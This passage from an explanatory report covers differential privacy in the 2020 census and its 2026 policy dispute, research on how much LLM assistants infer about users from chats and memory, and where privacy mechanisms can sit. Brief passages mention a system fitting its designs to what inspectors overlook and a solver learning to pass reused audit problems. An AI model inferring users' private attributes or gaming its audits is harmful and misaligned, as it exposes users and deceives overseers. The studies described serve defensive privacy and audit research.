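At each level, the Bureau divided the share again among counts such as total population, race, ethnicity and voting age. Suppose an adversary knows which group of blocks a woman lives in and everything else about her except her block. Her block doesn't affect the counts for larger areas, so only the block counts can help him. Their share is ρ = 0.103, equivalent to an ε of about 3.2, so they can change his odds by a factor of at most about 24, apart from the small δ. The division therefore protects her block much more than the total budget suggests, but it gives less protection to facts that also affect the counts for larger areas.

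After adding the noise, the Bureau's program post-processes the counts, working down from the nation to the blocks. At each level it finds non-negative whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts and add up to the figures for the level above. It then creates artificial records that match these numbers, and the Bureau makes its tables from those records.

The Census Bureau published each state's exact total population, because it determines how many seats the state has in Congress. It also published the exact number of housing units in each block. No finite ε can bound what an exact count discloses, so the formal guarantee applies only to what the other figures reveal beyond these counts.

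Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data and attacked the result. They did the same with two versions of the old method, which swapped 5 and 50 per cent of households.

| Protection applied to the 2010 data | Rebuilt records that match real answers | Correct inferences about the most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2010 tables | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5 per cent of households | 91.1% | 97.4% |
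| Swapping 50 per cent of households | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker does about as well as someone who guesses in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all households protected people less than the 2020 system did and made most statistics far less accurate. The researchers also tested suppression rules based on those of the 1980 census. These would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level tables for redistricting without guaranteeing protection against reconstruction.

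These tests cover one attack, and the Bureau was defending its own decision. An attacker who used every table might learn more, though the budget would still limit how much.

### What the noise did to the statistics

The noise matters most in small places. In the test on 2010 data, only 8 per cent of the artificial records matched a real person's answers in blocks with fewer than ten residents, compared with about 77 per cent in blocks with at least 1,000. People who draw voting districts combine many blocks, and Abowd and colleagues cite a 2021 Bureau study by Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata that found the redistricting data fit for that purpose. The noise is a bigger problem for users who need figures for a village or a small minority. *Differential Privacy’s Trade-Offs Matter for Policy Use* (Hullman and Nanayakkara, 2025) reports concern that noise affects small or marginalised populations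 most and so distorts assessments of equity.

A commenter on a blog post pointed out, for example, that the 2020 tables list 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a New York village whose residents are mostly Hasidic Jews. The commenter doubted the figure but could not tell whether it came from noise, a mistake on a form or 17 real people. Swapping had distorted the 2010 figures too, but the Bureau kept the details secret. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines accepts that the 2020 figures were less accurate and adds that their errors had become impossible to ignore.

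Researchers who use the data to study society may lose less. In October 2026, MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings* announced a study by Acquisti, Steed and Schnadower Mustri in *PNAS*. As the title indicates, the study mainly found that most published findings still hold when the data are protected. This is good evidence for using protected data in research, where conclusions often draw on data from many places and errors in individual counts can partly cancel, but it does not help a planner who needs the number of children in one village.

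### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" from all statistics published by two of its agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Statisticians must instead protect confidentiality by coarsening figures, through rounding, ranges or combined groups, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. The ban covers differential privacy. It also covers swapping, which the Census Bureau had used since 1990, according to *An American privacy emergency*, a post signed by Dwork and six other researchers. The law still makes it a crime to publish identifiable answers.

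Commerce Department spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said the department preferred coarsening in order to maintain public confidence, and that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had cast doubt on its statistics. She did not respond when a reporter asked for examples, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

In October 2025, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claimed that the 2020 census's privacy method had miscounted 14 states and given Democrats extra seats in Congress. The Census Bureau had added no noise to the state totals, so the method could not have moved a seat between states. Ruggles, who had criticised both the reconstruction attack and the 2020 system, said that neither differential privacy nor swapping could affect the allocation of seats, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic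 Changes*.

Opponents of the order argue that coarsening can make statistics less useful without making them safe. Dwork and her co-signers imagine a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid exposing any single firm, statisticians publish only the number of employees for pairs of firms: the two in each town, the two breweries, the two bottlers, and the two firms that are publicly owned, which are the brewery in the north and the bottler in the south. Let B be the total for the southern town, C the total for the breweries and E the total for the publicly owned firms. The southern brewery then has exactly

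(B + C − E)/2

employees. If the three totals are 26, 32 and 18, it has 20. Audit Expert blocked the same kind of calculation in the Accounts department. Statisticians can prevent it by checking all the tables together and withholding more of them, at the cost of the local detail that users want.

John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who helped design the 2020 system, said in MTPR's story that the 2030 redistricting data would have to be completely redesigned and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) notes that even critics of the 2020 methods fear the order will reduce access to information about local communities.

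The way the department reached its decision is also disputed. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that the department sought no public or expert comment beforehand. Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee* reports that the order also appears to have bypassed the Bureau's committee on confidentiality, and that the Bureau made a political appointee co-chair of that committee in late July. On August 19, the department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026).

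Bureau officials answered questions about the order at a statistical conference in August. According to attendees' notes described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, they confirmed that the Bureau would stop publishing entire datasets but denied that the change had a political purpose. One official said that small populations had always been the hardest to protect and were also the most hurt by the protections.

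The order has already disrupted the American Community Survey, the Bureau's yearly survey of income, education, commuting and other subjects. The Bureau released the first figures for 2025 at the end of October 2026, about six weeks late, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The next set would normally appear in December, but the Bureau's calendar listed no date for it. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau is designing that census now.

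## How much can an AI system infer from the problems people bring it?

The attacks on census tables and bank records combined many statistics about the same people. A solver that receives one asker's problems month after month can combine them in a similar way, but from sentences instead of counts. It may infer who is asking even if it never passes anything on to advertisers or other users, and a budget for the asker would have to limit that inference.

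*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) also separates stored memories, which restate what the user wrote, from inferences, which go beyond it. A request for help with a sick-leave email is evidence about the user's job, manager and health, even if she has described none of them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable, sometimes because it misrepresented them.

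### Attributes that the text does not state

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Beyond Memorization*, that language models can infer age, place, occupation and other attributes from text that does not state them. In one of their examples, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. They tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles. The most accurate model was right about 85 per cent of the time on its first guess, at a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Software that strips out names and places did not prevent the inferences, because it left in regional slang and other hints.

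The 85 per cent covers only facts that a careful human reader could find. The researchers labelled 1,184 attributes by hand, whereas there would have been 4,160 if every profile had revealed all eight. They also chose forums where people were likely to give such facts away. The result therefore does not measure how often an ordinary message reveals anything.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, and that 76.5 per cent of its first guesses were right. People talk about themselves a lot when discussing their mental health, so these figures are probably near the upper end of what a single conversation reveals.

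### Eighty conversations with one assistant

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured how much more an assistant can infer about a user over a longer series of requests. They created 300 simulated users, each with 24 attributes copied from one respondent to a US census survey. A language model played each user and brought a new request to the assistant in each of 80 sessions. The assistant's model summarised every session, and after every fifth session it tried to infer all 24 attributes from the accumulated summaries.

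Summaries accumulated in every run, but the assistant could consult them while talking to the user in only half. By the end, the model correctly inferred 59.3 per cent of the attributes when the assistant had this memory and 53.3 per cent when it did not, averaged over four assistants. In the early sessions, memory sometimes made less difference or reduced the leak, because conversations with memory were shorter. The gap appeared later and generally widened.

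The cause was a feedback loop in ordinary, helpful conversation. A user mentions changing shifts, and the summary records it. In a later session the assistant gives advice that assumes shift work, and the user confirms it and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. About 38 per cent of the replies with memory included something from an earlier session. When Kaneko and colleagues removed every mention of some attributes from the assistant's replies for ten sessions, users disclosed those attributes less often. The reduction was about twice as large as expected from each mention's effect on the user's next message alone, so one mention also makes later ones more likely.

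Users could not escape the loop by declining to answer. When Kaneko and colleagues told the simulated users not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who had it. A refusal was three times as likely from an uninsured user, a privacy loss of ln 3, or about 1.1. After a refusal, the model's next guess was right more often for uninsured users (41 per cent instead of 27) and less often for insured ones (71 instead of 90). Auditors of statistical databases had the same problem, and in principle the same remedy applies, which is for users to decline every question about insurance, whatever the answer would be. The simulated refusals depend on what a language model treats as sensitive, so real people's rates may differ.

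Kaneko and colleagues compared several countermeasures on two of the assistants. A separate model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with earlier sessions.

| Condition | Attributes inferred | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no protection | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Block messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
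| Block messages that even hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Anonymise the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymise the summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tell the assistant not to state or assume attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The instruction to the assistant was the best compromise, because it removed the extra leakage from memory and kept most of the gain in quality. But it doesn't reduce the 53 per cent that the model infers without memory, and it works only if the provider adds it and the model follows it. Users who distrust the assistant need a method they can run themselves, and all three methods that act on the user's messages lose much of the benefit of memory.

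An attacker could achieve some of the remaining success without reading any messages, since assuming that everyone has health insurance is usually right. The success rates of 90 per cent for insured users and 27 per cent for uninsured users suggest a good deal of this kind of guessing. As with the census reconstruction, people whose answers are easy to guess can make the average look alarming, while the same average can hide how often the attack succeeds on unusual people.

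A small test with real people gave a similar result. Eight participants each held 30 conversations about matters in their own lives, after the researchers had asked them not to state any of eight attributes. The model got three to six of the eight right for each person, and for seven participants these included at least one they could not remember stating. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 240 people and found them little better than chance at judging what a model could infer from a short text. Their attempts to rewrite the texts prevented the inference 28 per cent of the time. Someone who tracked her own privacy budget by intuition would probably misjudge how much she had revealed.

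### From three facts to 120 attributes

A profile can also grow because the model makes things up. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person, followed by eight rounds of new messages, and asked them to keep a profile up to date. By the last round, the profiles kept by GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 had grown to more than 120 attributes, while GPT-5.4-nano's had 15.

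This pilot used only two invented people, and the prompt told the models not to remove a profile entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. The design itself therefore made the profiles grow, so only the differences between models are informative. Contradicted entries sometimes stayed anyway. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile of someone who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

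The models probably invented many of the attributes. In a separate and much larger test, the same models wrote texts such as dating profiles and gift suggestions for 150 fictional people, again from three facts each. A judge model found no adequate support for 35 to 49 per cent of the claims about the person, depending on the model that wrote them. The share was 58 per cent when the models described the person's home and 27 per cent when they chose a birthday present. Sun and colleagues did not measure this share for the profiles in the pilot.

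The length of a profile is a poor measure of privacy loss. A profile is post-processing of the user's messages, so even 120 attributes cannot contain more information about her than the messages did. If a model guesses that a user lives in a minimalist flat because she is a software engineer, the guess adds no information about her. It may still affect how the model treats her, and a privacy budget would not prevent that.

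### A score for the whole conversation

Most masking software checks one message at a time. CAMP, a program that sits between the user and the model, scores the conversation as a whole. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, gives each type of personal detail a weight w, such as 0.85 for a medical condition, 0.60 for a name or a salary, 0.50 for a location and 0.30 for an employer. The score after turn t is

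CPE(t) = Σ w(v) × (1 + α × deg(v)),

where the sum covers every type v detected so far, deg(v) is the number of other types detected, and α is 0.3. A name alone scores 0.60. A name and a city score 1.10 × 1.3 = 1.43, and adding a salary brings the score to 1.70 × 1.6 = 2.72. Once the score reaches a threshold, 2.0 in the main test, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the history with consistent fake ones and restores the real ones in the model's reply.

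Panjwani tested CAMP on four synthetic conversations of seven to ten turns, about health care, hiring, finance and general matters. He reports that no real details reached the model, compared with three to six types of detail under message-by-message masking. This result cannot be true of the whole conversation, because CAMP forwards ordinary details unaltered until the score reaches the threshold. In the general conversation, the score had passed 1.5 by turn 3, which requires at least two types of detail, but masking, which starts at a score of 2.0, began only at turn 5.

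CAMP also misses what users don't state outright. Her salary is the only detail in Costa's three problems that CAMP would certainly look for. If it also counted her question about maternity pay as a medical condition, the score would be (0.60 + 0.85) × 1.3, or about 1.89, and CAMP would forward all three problems unmasked. The four-person department, which did most to identify her, adds nothing to the score. A second detail of a type already seen also adds nothing, so someone who names ten places scores the same as someone who names one, whereas a privacy budget would count each disclosure.

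### A measured leak and a proven bound

These studies measure what particular attackers achieved. When Kaneko and colleagues gave the same summaries to two stronger models, both inferred more.

| Model that reads the summaries | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own model | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.3% | 58.5% |

The users and their messages had not changed. The instruction to the assistant also looked less effective when Kimi K3 was given one assistant's summaries. It inferred 58 per cent of the attributes with the instruction and 62 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

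A measured leak sets a minimum for ε. Suppose a yes-or-no fact is equally likely to be true or false. If an attacker guesses it correctly 85 per cent of the time, ε must be at least ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. At 99 per cent, the minimum rises to 4.6. A privacy budget sets a maximum for ε, and with a maximum of 1, no attacker can guess correctly more than 73 per cent of the time, whatever model they use. Messages that the asker sends unaltered have no finite ε, because the solver can always tell two different messages apart, even if today's models infer little from the difference.

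The distinction matters most for records that last. The Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' test dated from 2012 to early 2016, years before GPT-4 existed. Testing those comments against 2016 software would have given a reassuring result, but that result would have been out of date by 2023. CAMP's threshold offers no better assurance, because a score of 2.0 does not limit the odds of a correct inference. Panjwani calls CAMP's guarantees heuristic and proposes adding differential privacy later.

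Measurements are still useful when a bound is too loose to guide decisions. For a patient with twenty documents, the group-privacy bound of ε = 200 allows almost any leak, and only an attack on the actual system could show whether the leak is large. But a failed attack would be weak evidence that another attacker would also fail.

### Mathematics, code and engineering

Nearly all this evidence comes from personal conversations. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulation, the requests covered work, money, health, family and travel. The model that wrote them was given the user's full profile, so they may contain more hints about the user than real requests do. Someone who asks for a proof of an inequality presumably reveals much less.

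Direct measurements of what technical requests reveal about the asker are hard to find. *DAIQ* (2025) comes closest, testing whether models infer gender and race from a question alone. One of its questions is how to become proficient in software development. Anyone might ask that, so a model's answer shows more about whether it will guess than whether it can guess correctly. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) instead studies how describing the user affects the code a model writes, using more than 35,000 solutions to coding tasks. When the prompt described the person asking, the code was correct less often, by 1.54 percentage points on average. A model that is told who is asking may therefore write different code, but this doesn't show whether it could infer who is asking from the task.

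The percentages from personal chat should not carry over to narrow technical problems, but inferences may accumulate in the same way. A structural engineer's questions might mention a national building standard one week and a soil type or a deadline the next, and together these could point to one project. A solver that remembers the project could ask whether a new calculation is for the same bridge, and the engineer would have good reason to say yes. Costa's duty rota was also a technical problem, and it narrowed the asker to four people even though a solver could treat it as pure scheduling.

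## Where must the privacy mechanism sit to limit the solver?

A privacy budget limits what anyone can infer from a mechanism's output, and post-processing extends that limit to everything they compute from it. It gives no protection against someone who reads the private data before the mechanism acts. Whether a budget can limit a solver therefore depends on where the mechanism sits along the path that a problem takes:

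asker → message → solver → stored memory or training data → output that others see.

Costa's question about maternity pay travels along this path. If noise enters only at the last step, the solver has already read the question.

| Where the protection acts | Whose inferences it limits | What the solver still reads |
|---|---|---|
| The solver's output | Other people who see the output | Every message and stored note |
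| Training on logs | Anyone who uses the trained model | Messages in the current session |
| Writing or reading memory | The solver in later sessions | Messages in the current session |
| Encryption or secure hardware | The company that runs the solver | The true message |
| A trusted intermediary | The solver and everyone after it | Noisy totals or selections |
| The asker's own device | The solver and everyone after it | Noisy messages |

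### Noise in the output

Noise in a solver's output can protect an asker from other people. If a company published noisy counts of the subjects its users ask about, readers would learn little about Costa, but the solver that answered her could still infer as much about her as it could without the noise.

A filter on the output may not even protect her from other people. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that keeps long-term notes about its user and answers requests from outside applications. A meal-planning application cannot read the notes or ask whether the user has diabetes, but it may detect that the assistant keeps suggesting low-sugar meals. Kim and colleagues built pairs of note collections that differed only in entries implying a private attribute. They sent the assistant the same 16 requests with each collection and trained a classifier to tell from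 the answers which one it had used.

The classifier's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was between 0.84 and 0.94 when three language models received the text of the notes. It was still between 0.79 and 0.89 when a filter deleted sensitive material from the finished answers.

### Private training on logs

A company can also apply differential privacy when it trains the next version of a solver on its users' logs. To protect each person rather than each message, the training program combines everything one person contributes to a step, scales the result down if it exceeds a fixed size, and adds noise to the total over all users. The new model's weights then depend only slightly on Costa, so nobody can learn much about her from them. But the model still reads what she types, and it would infer just as much from her question about maternity pay if it had been trained without her logs.

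In their survey of assistants that adapt to one user, *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) add that private training does not hide the raw logs from whoever does the training. They also point out that protecting a person's entire history suits only models that learn from many people. If an assistant adapts to Costa alone, this protection requires the adapted model to look almost the same whoever its user is, which defeats the purpose of adapting it.

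Designers can protect a smaller unit, such as a single preference, but accuracy falls quickly as the unit grows. Lin and colleagues fitted simple preference models for 24 invented users at ε = 16. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 per cent, fell from 79.1 per cent when the guarantee covered one choice to 57.2 per cent when it covered 16 choices together. For 24 real users of a film-rating site, it fell from 55.6 to 50.2 per cent.

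### Private memory

Many assistants store notes between sessions, and a privacy mechanism can act when the assistant writes a note or when it reads one. For example, the user's device can replace names and diagnoses with placeholders before a note reaches the company. Lin and colleagues warn that an observer may still infer an attribute from which placeholders occur together, and this method has no budget to limit such inferences.

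Kim and colleagues' own system controls reading of the notes and keeps a separate budget for each private attribute. Only a trusted program may read them. It chooses one instruction, called a view, from a fixed public list. One view, for example, asks for blood-sugar-conscious advice. The language model receives the request and the view but never the notes. For each request, the program follows four steps.

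1. It decides which notes to read from the request and its own earlier outputs, without looking at what the notes contain.
2. It lists every private attribute that those notes might reveal. A note about cheap low-sugar meals might reveal both diabetes and debt, so reading it uses both budgets.
3. If all the affected budgets can cover a cost of ε, it scores how well each view suits the notes and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(εu/(2Δ)). Here u is the view's score, from 0 to 1, and Δ is the most that changing the notes about one attribute can alter a score.
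4. If any of those budgets is too low, it returns a generic view, which costs nothing.

The rule in step 3 is called the exponential mechanism. In the main test, each attribute had a total budget of 2, enough for three selections at ε = 2/3. With four views and Δ = 1, a view that scores 1 when the others score 0 has a 32 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 25 per cent if all four scored the same.

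This protection lowered the classifier's AUC to between 0.49 and 0.54. A separate model rated the answers as more personal than those of an assistant without the notes, but much of that gain may have little to do with the notes. With one of the language models, the score for giving users with the attribute the advice they needed rose from 0.426 to 0.506, but the score for giving users without the attribute advice that wrongly assumed it rose almost as much, from 0.044 to 0.119. The assistant seems to have given everyone more specific advice, as one would expect when the selections depend so little on the notes.

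The guarantee also depends on counting the privacy loss for every attribute a read affects, selecting views at random, and keeping internal scores private. When Kim and colleagues counted the loss for only one of the attributes that each read affected, the ledger recorded a loss of 2 when the true loss was 4. When the program always picked the highest-scoring view, no finite ε applied and the AUC rose to 0.754. When selection stayed random but the program disclosed its highest internal score, that score alone gave an AUC of 0.976. The guarantee does not cover programs that find notes by searching their contents, as many memory systems do.

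Even with every rule in place, the budget limits only what the model learns from old notes. The system treats each new request as public, so a request that mentions insulin reveals diabetes directly. A budget on reading must also cover every copy of a note. Lin and colleagues cite a test on 200 pairs of invented profiles in which a private fact could still be recovered 73.5 per cent of the time after the system deleted the original note, because notes derived from it remained. The rate fell to zero when the system also deleted or rebuilt those notes.

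### Encryption and secure hardware

Other protections hide the problem from the company that runs the solver. With homomorphic encryption, Costa's device encrypts her message, the company's computers do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, and her device decrypts the result. In secure multiparty computation, several servers each hold a share that is meaningless by itself, and they can read the message only if they collude. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) describes both as requiring heavy computation or communication.

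They use a trusted execution environment instead, which is a protected area of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Costa's device can check a signed fingerprint of the code inside before it sends anything. These areas are slow, so SpliTEE hands the heaviest calculations to a fast graphics chip that the operator can observe. Before the protected area sends a list of numbers x to the chip, it adds random noise r. The chip multiplies the sum by a matrix W of the model's weights and returns

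W(x + r) = Wx + Wr.

The protected area then subtracts Wr and continues with the correct result. An attacker who saw the chip's inputs could reconstruct prompts with almost 80 per cent accuracy when no noise was added, but with the noise did not do significantly better than by guessing words that unrelated prompts share. The system ran nearly twice as fast as one that stayed entirely inside the protected area.

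SpliTEE uses differential privacy to calibrate this noise, but the ε applies only to what the chip's operator sees. The protected area removes the noise after each multiplication, so the model works on the true text and can infer as much as it could without the noise. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation have the same limitation, because the answer still depends on everything in the message.

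How much this matters depends on the reason for the protection. If Costa is worried about the company's staff or its advertisers, secure hardware is a good answer, as long as the operator cannot learn her message from side channels such as timing. SpliTEE does not address side channels. Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a system might fit its designs to what its inspectors overlook, and running a model inside a protected area does not make it less able to do that.

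### Totals and selections from an intermediary

A trusted intermediary can limit the solver when the task needs only facts about a group. Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees wants a solver to plan training courses around the problems its staff find hard. The intermediary collects one problem from each employee, sorts the problems into 50 subjects, and sends the solver a noisy count for each subject. At ε = 1, each count is typically off by 1.4 people, which barely affects the plan. The solver can learn very little about an employee such as Costa, however capable it is. This is the central model, in which people give their true data to a trusted party that adds noise to the results.

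An intermediary can also pass on selected words. Zhang describes DP-KSA, which drafts a separate answer from each private document and then privately selects words that appear often across the drafts. The model that writes the final answer receives only those keywords, so the budget limits what it can learn about the documents. The model that writes the drafts reads the documents, so it has to run on the trusted side.

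These methods work because no single person's data matters much to the result. Costa's duty rota concerns four particular people, and an intermediary that hid their circumstances would also hide the constraints the solver needs.

### Noise on the asker's side

In the local model, each person's device adds noise before anything leaves it. A randomiser R is ε-locally differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ that the person might have and every set S of outputs,

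Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(x′) ∈ S].

The solver, its operator, its stored notes and any later model that trains on the logs all come after the randomiser, so the same ε applies to everything they compute from its output, and Costa has to trust only her own device.

Local methods are less accurate than central ones. At ε = 1, a trusted curator needs about 1,400 people to reduce the typical error in a count to 0.1 per cent of the group's size, whereas a randomised-response survey needs about 920,000. The gap is far wider for some tasks. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) shows that local methods need exponentially more data than central ones to learn parity functions, which depend on whether an odd number of certain yes-or-no attributes are true.

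A single asker has no crowd over which to average the noise. Suppose Costa's device may send one of 100 standard problems. If all are equally likely, no ε-private method can send the right one with a probability above

e^ε/(e^ε + 99),

which is 2.7 per cent at ε = 1. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the device needs an ε of about 6.8.

Developers of private language-model services often protect each token (a word or part of a word) rather than the whole message. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user's device turns each token into a list of numbers and randomises every number before sending it. In the simplest version, a number v between −c and c becomes A with probability (A + v)/(2A) and −A otherwise. If c = 1, A = 5 and v = 0.5, the device sends 5 with 55 per cent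 probability and −5 with 45 per cent. The average is still 0.5, but either value could easily have come from a different v.

The privacy losses from each number accumulate. If each token has 64 numbers at these settings, Gu and colleagues' formula gives a μ of about 3.3 for two tokens whose numbers all lie at opposite extremes. An adversary who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm could then tell them apart about 95 per cent of the time. For two messages that differ this much in each of 100 tokens, μ is ten times as large and the noise hides almost nothing. A larger A gives more privacy but preserves less of the meaning.

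A second model can repair some of the damage without weakening the guarantee. Gu and colleagues train extra inputs that help the server's model handle noisy text. An earlier system, InferDPT, uses a small model on the user's device to turn the server's garbled reply into coherent text that fits the original prompt. The small model may read the true prompt because its output stays on the device. But if Costa pastes the repaired text into her next message, she sends the solver information that the first message's budget does not cover.

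### Why the ledger must cover every turn

The post-processing guarantee covers anything the solver does with a message, but not Costa's later replies. If the solver's rota puts Dubois on a Tuesday and Costa replies that he cannot work on Tuesdays, her reply draws on private facts again, so her device must randomise it and count it against the privacy budget. The privacy losses add up by basic composition, which *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) applies to several randomisers used on one person's data.

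*Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that, for some tasks, a system that can return to the same people repeatedly needs data from exponentially fewer people than one that hears from each person once. A privacy budget that covers only opening messages might therefore leave out the most informative part of a conversation, the user's answers to follow-up questions.

Sending a message can also reveal private information about Costa, whatever the message says. Suppose she would ask about maternity pay only if she were pregnant, and her device scrambles every word but sends nothing when she has no question. A message then proves that she is pregnant, so no finite ε bounds the disclosure. If the device sent a message 60 per cent of the time when she was pregnant and 40 per cent of the time when she was not, the sending alone would use ln 1.5, or about 0.41, of her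 privacy budget. A simpler design would send one message at the same time every day and treat "no problem today" as one more input to randomise.

Choosing what to ask for next raises the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that books appointments for someone who cannot attend in the evening. The assistant revises its own instructions using private examples, in K steps that cost ε₀ each. It then spends ε_v to select the final instructions and at most B to read its notes. An observer who sees the instructions and all the exchanges with the booking service can learn at most

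Kε₀ + ε_v + B.

Ten steps at 0.1 each, a selection at 0.5 and a reading budget of 2 add up to 3.5. Any failure allowances also add up.

This total holds only if the assistant chooses the appointment from those protected outputs and public information. Suppose the assistant instead checks the user's real calendar and never requests an evening appointment because the user is busy then. Differential privacy then requires that it request one with probability at most δ for an otherwise identical user who is free in the evening. In practice, the assistant must either give up evening appointments for both users or sometimes book one that the busy user cannot attend. Lin and colleagues derived this conflict mathematically and did not measure it. None of the studies they rechecked followed a private fact through booking, later learning and deletion.

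Lin and colleagues point out that neither deleting a note nor renewing the user's consent restores the budget, because the booking service keeps the information it has already received.

### Hiding questions from other analysts

Database researchers have also tried to protect the people who ask the questions. *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State* (Dwork, Naor and Vadhan, 2012) considers curators who coordinate their noise across queries. Such a curator can usefully answer exponentially many counting queries about n people, whereas one who answers each query independently can usefully answer only about n². But coordinated answers may reveal what other analysts have asked, so a company could learn what its competitor is studying.

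Dwork and colleagues require that what one analyst sees be almost equally likely whichever questions the others ask. Their mechanism has two layers. The inner layer answers everyone's queries about the records under differential privacy. The outer layer runs a separate private algorithm on those answers for each analyst, to hide the small differences that other analysts' questions might cause in them.

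The second layer makes the answers less accurate. As a share of the number of records, n, the error falls in proportion to 1/n^(1/4) rather than 1/√n. For a million records, ignoring other factors, that is about 3 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (2012) instead proposes giving all analysts the same summary of the database. The curator separately answers the few queries that the summary gets wrong, and only for the analysts who asked them.

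Dwork and colleagues' mechanism does not protect an analyst if several others pool their answers, and it does not hide her questions from the curator, who has to read them. A solver also has to read Costa's problems, so the mechanism could hide them from other users but not from the solver. Private information retrieval lets a server return a record from a library without learning which one the reader wanted. This works because the server only has to look up the record, not understand a problem.

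### Feedback from repeated tests

A budget can also limit what a solver or its developers learn from repeated tests. Developers usually set aside some data, called a holdout set, to test a model on cases it has not seen. If they use each score to design the next version, they fit the model to the holdout set, and the scores become too optimistic. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, place a mechanism called Thresholdout between the holdout set and the developers.

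Thresholdout compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the difference is below a noisy threshold, it returns the training score, so the developers learn only that the two roughly agree. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one unit from a budget. The comparison uses the sparse vector technique, and an overfitted model uses up budget just as a day when many staff are off sick does. The number of tests can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size.

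Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes, and a coin toss decided each case's label, so no model could truly be more than 50 per cent accurate. A simulated analyst looked for attributes correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The combination appeared to be over 63 per cent accurate on an ordinary holdout set. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, although its threshold meant that a reported score could be off by up to four percentage points. The noise and threshold were smaller than the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee this result.

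Repeated audits of a solver have the same weakness. If auditors reuse a fixed set of test problems and report every score, the developers, or a solver that trains on the reports, can learn to pass those particular problems. The auditors could use Thresholdout, or report only passes and failures and limit the number of failures they report. Twenty such results have 1,048,576 possible sequences, but only 211 if the auditors stop after the second failure. By Dwork and colleagues' argument, a twenty-first design is then at most 211 times as likely to get a misleading result as one chosen in advance. A chance of one in a million would therefore stay below one in 4,700. Short reports do not protect askers this way, because a single bit can reveal whether Costa is pregnant.

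Both methods protect the particular test problems but not the auditors' general standards. If the same auditors consistently overlook a flaw, accurate scores will reward designs that contain it, even on new test problems.

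## Can a problem be disguised and still be solved?

A randomiser on Costa's device limits what the solver learns, but the solver then works on whatever problem the randomised message describes. If that is not her problem, even a perfect solution is useless to her. Local privacy limits how often her problem can reach the solver, and the limit for 100 standard problems is one case of a general rule.

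### The limit for N problems

Suppose an asker may hold any of N problems, all equally likely, and each needs a different solution. Her device sends an ε-private message, and the solver returns one solution. Write p(i|k) for the probability that the solver returns the solution to problem i when she holds problem k. The solution is post-processing of the message, so for any two problems i and k,

p(i|i) ≤ e^ε × p(i|k).

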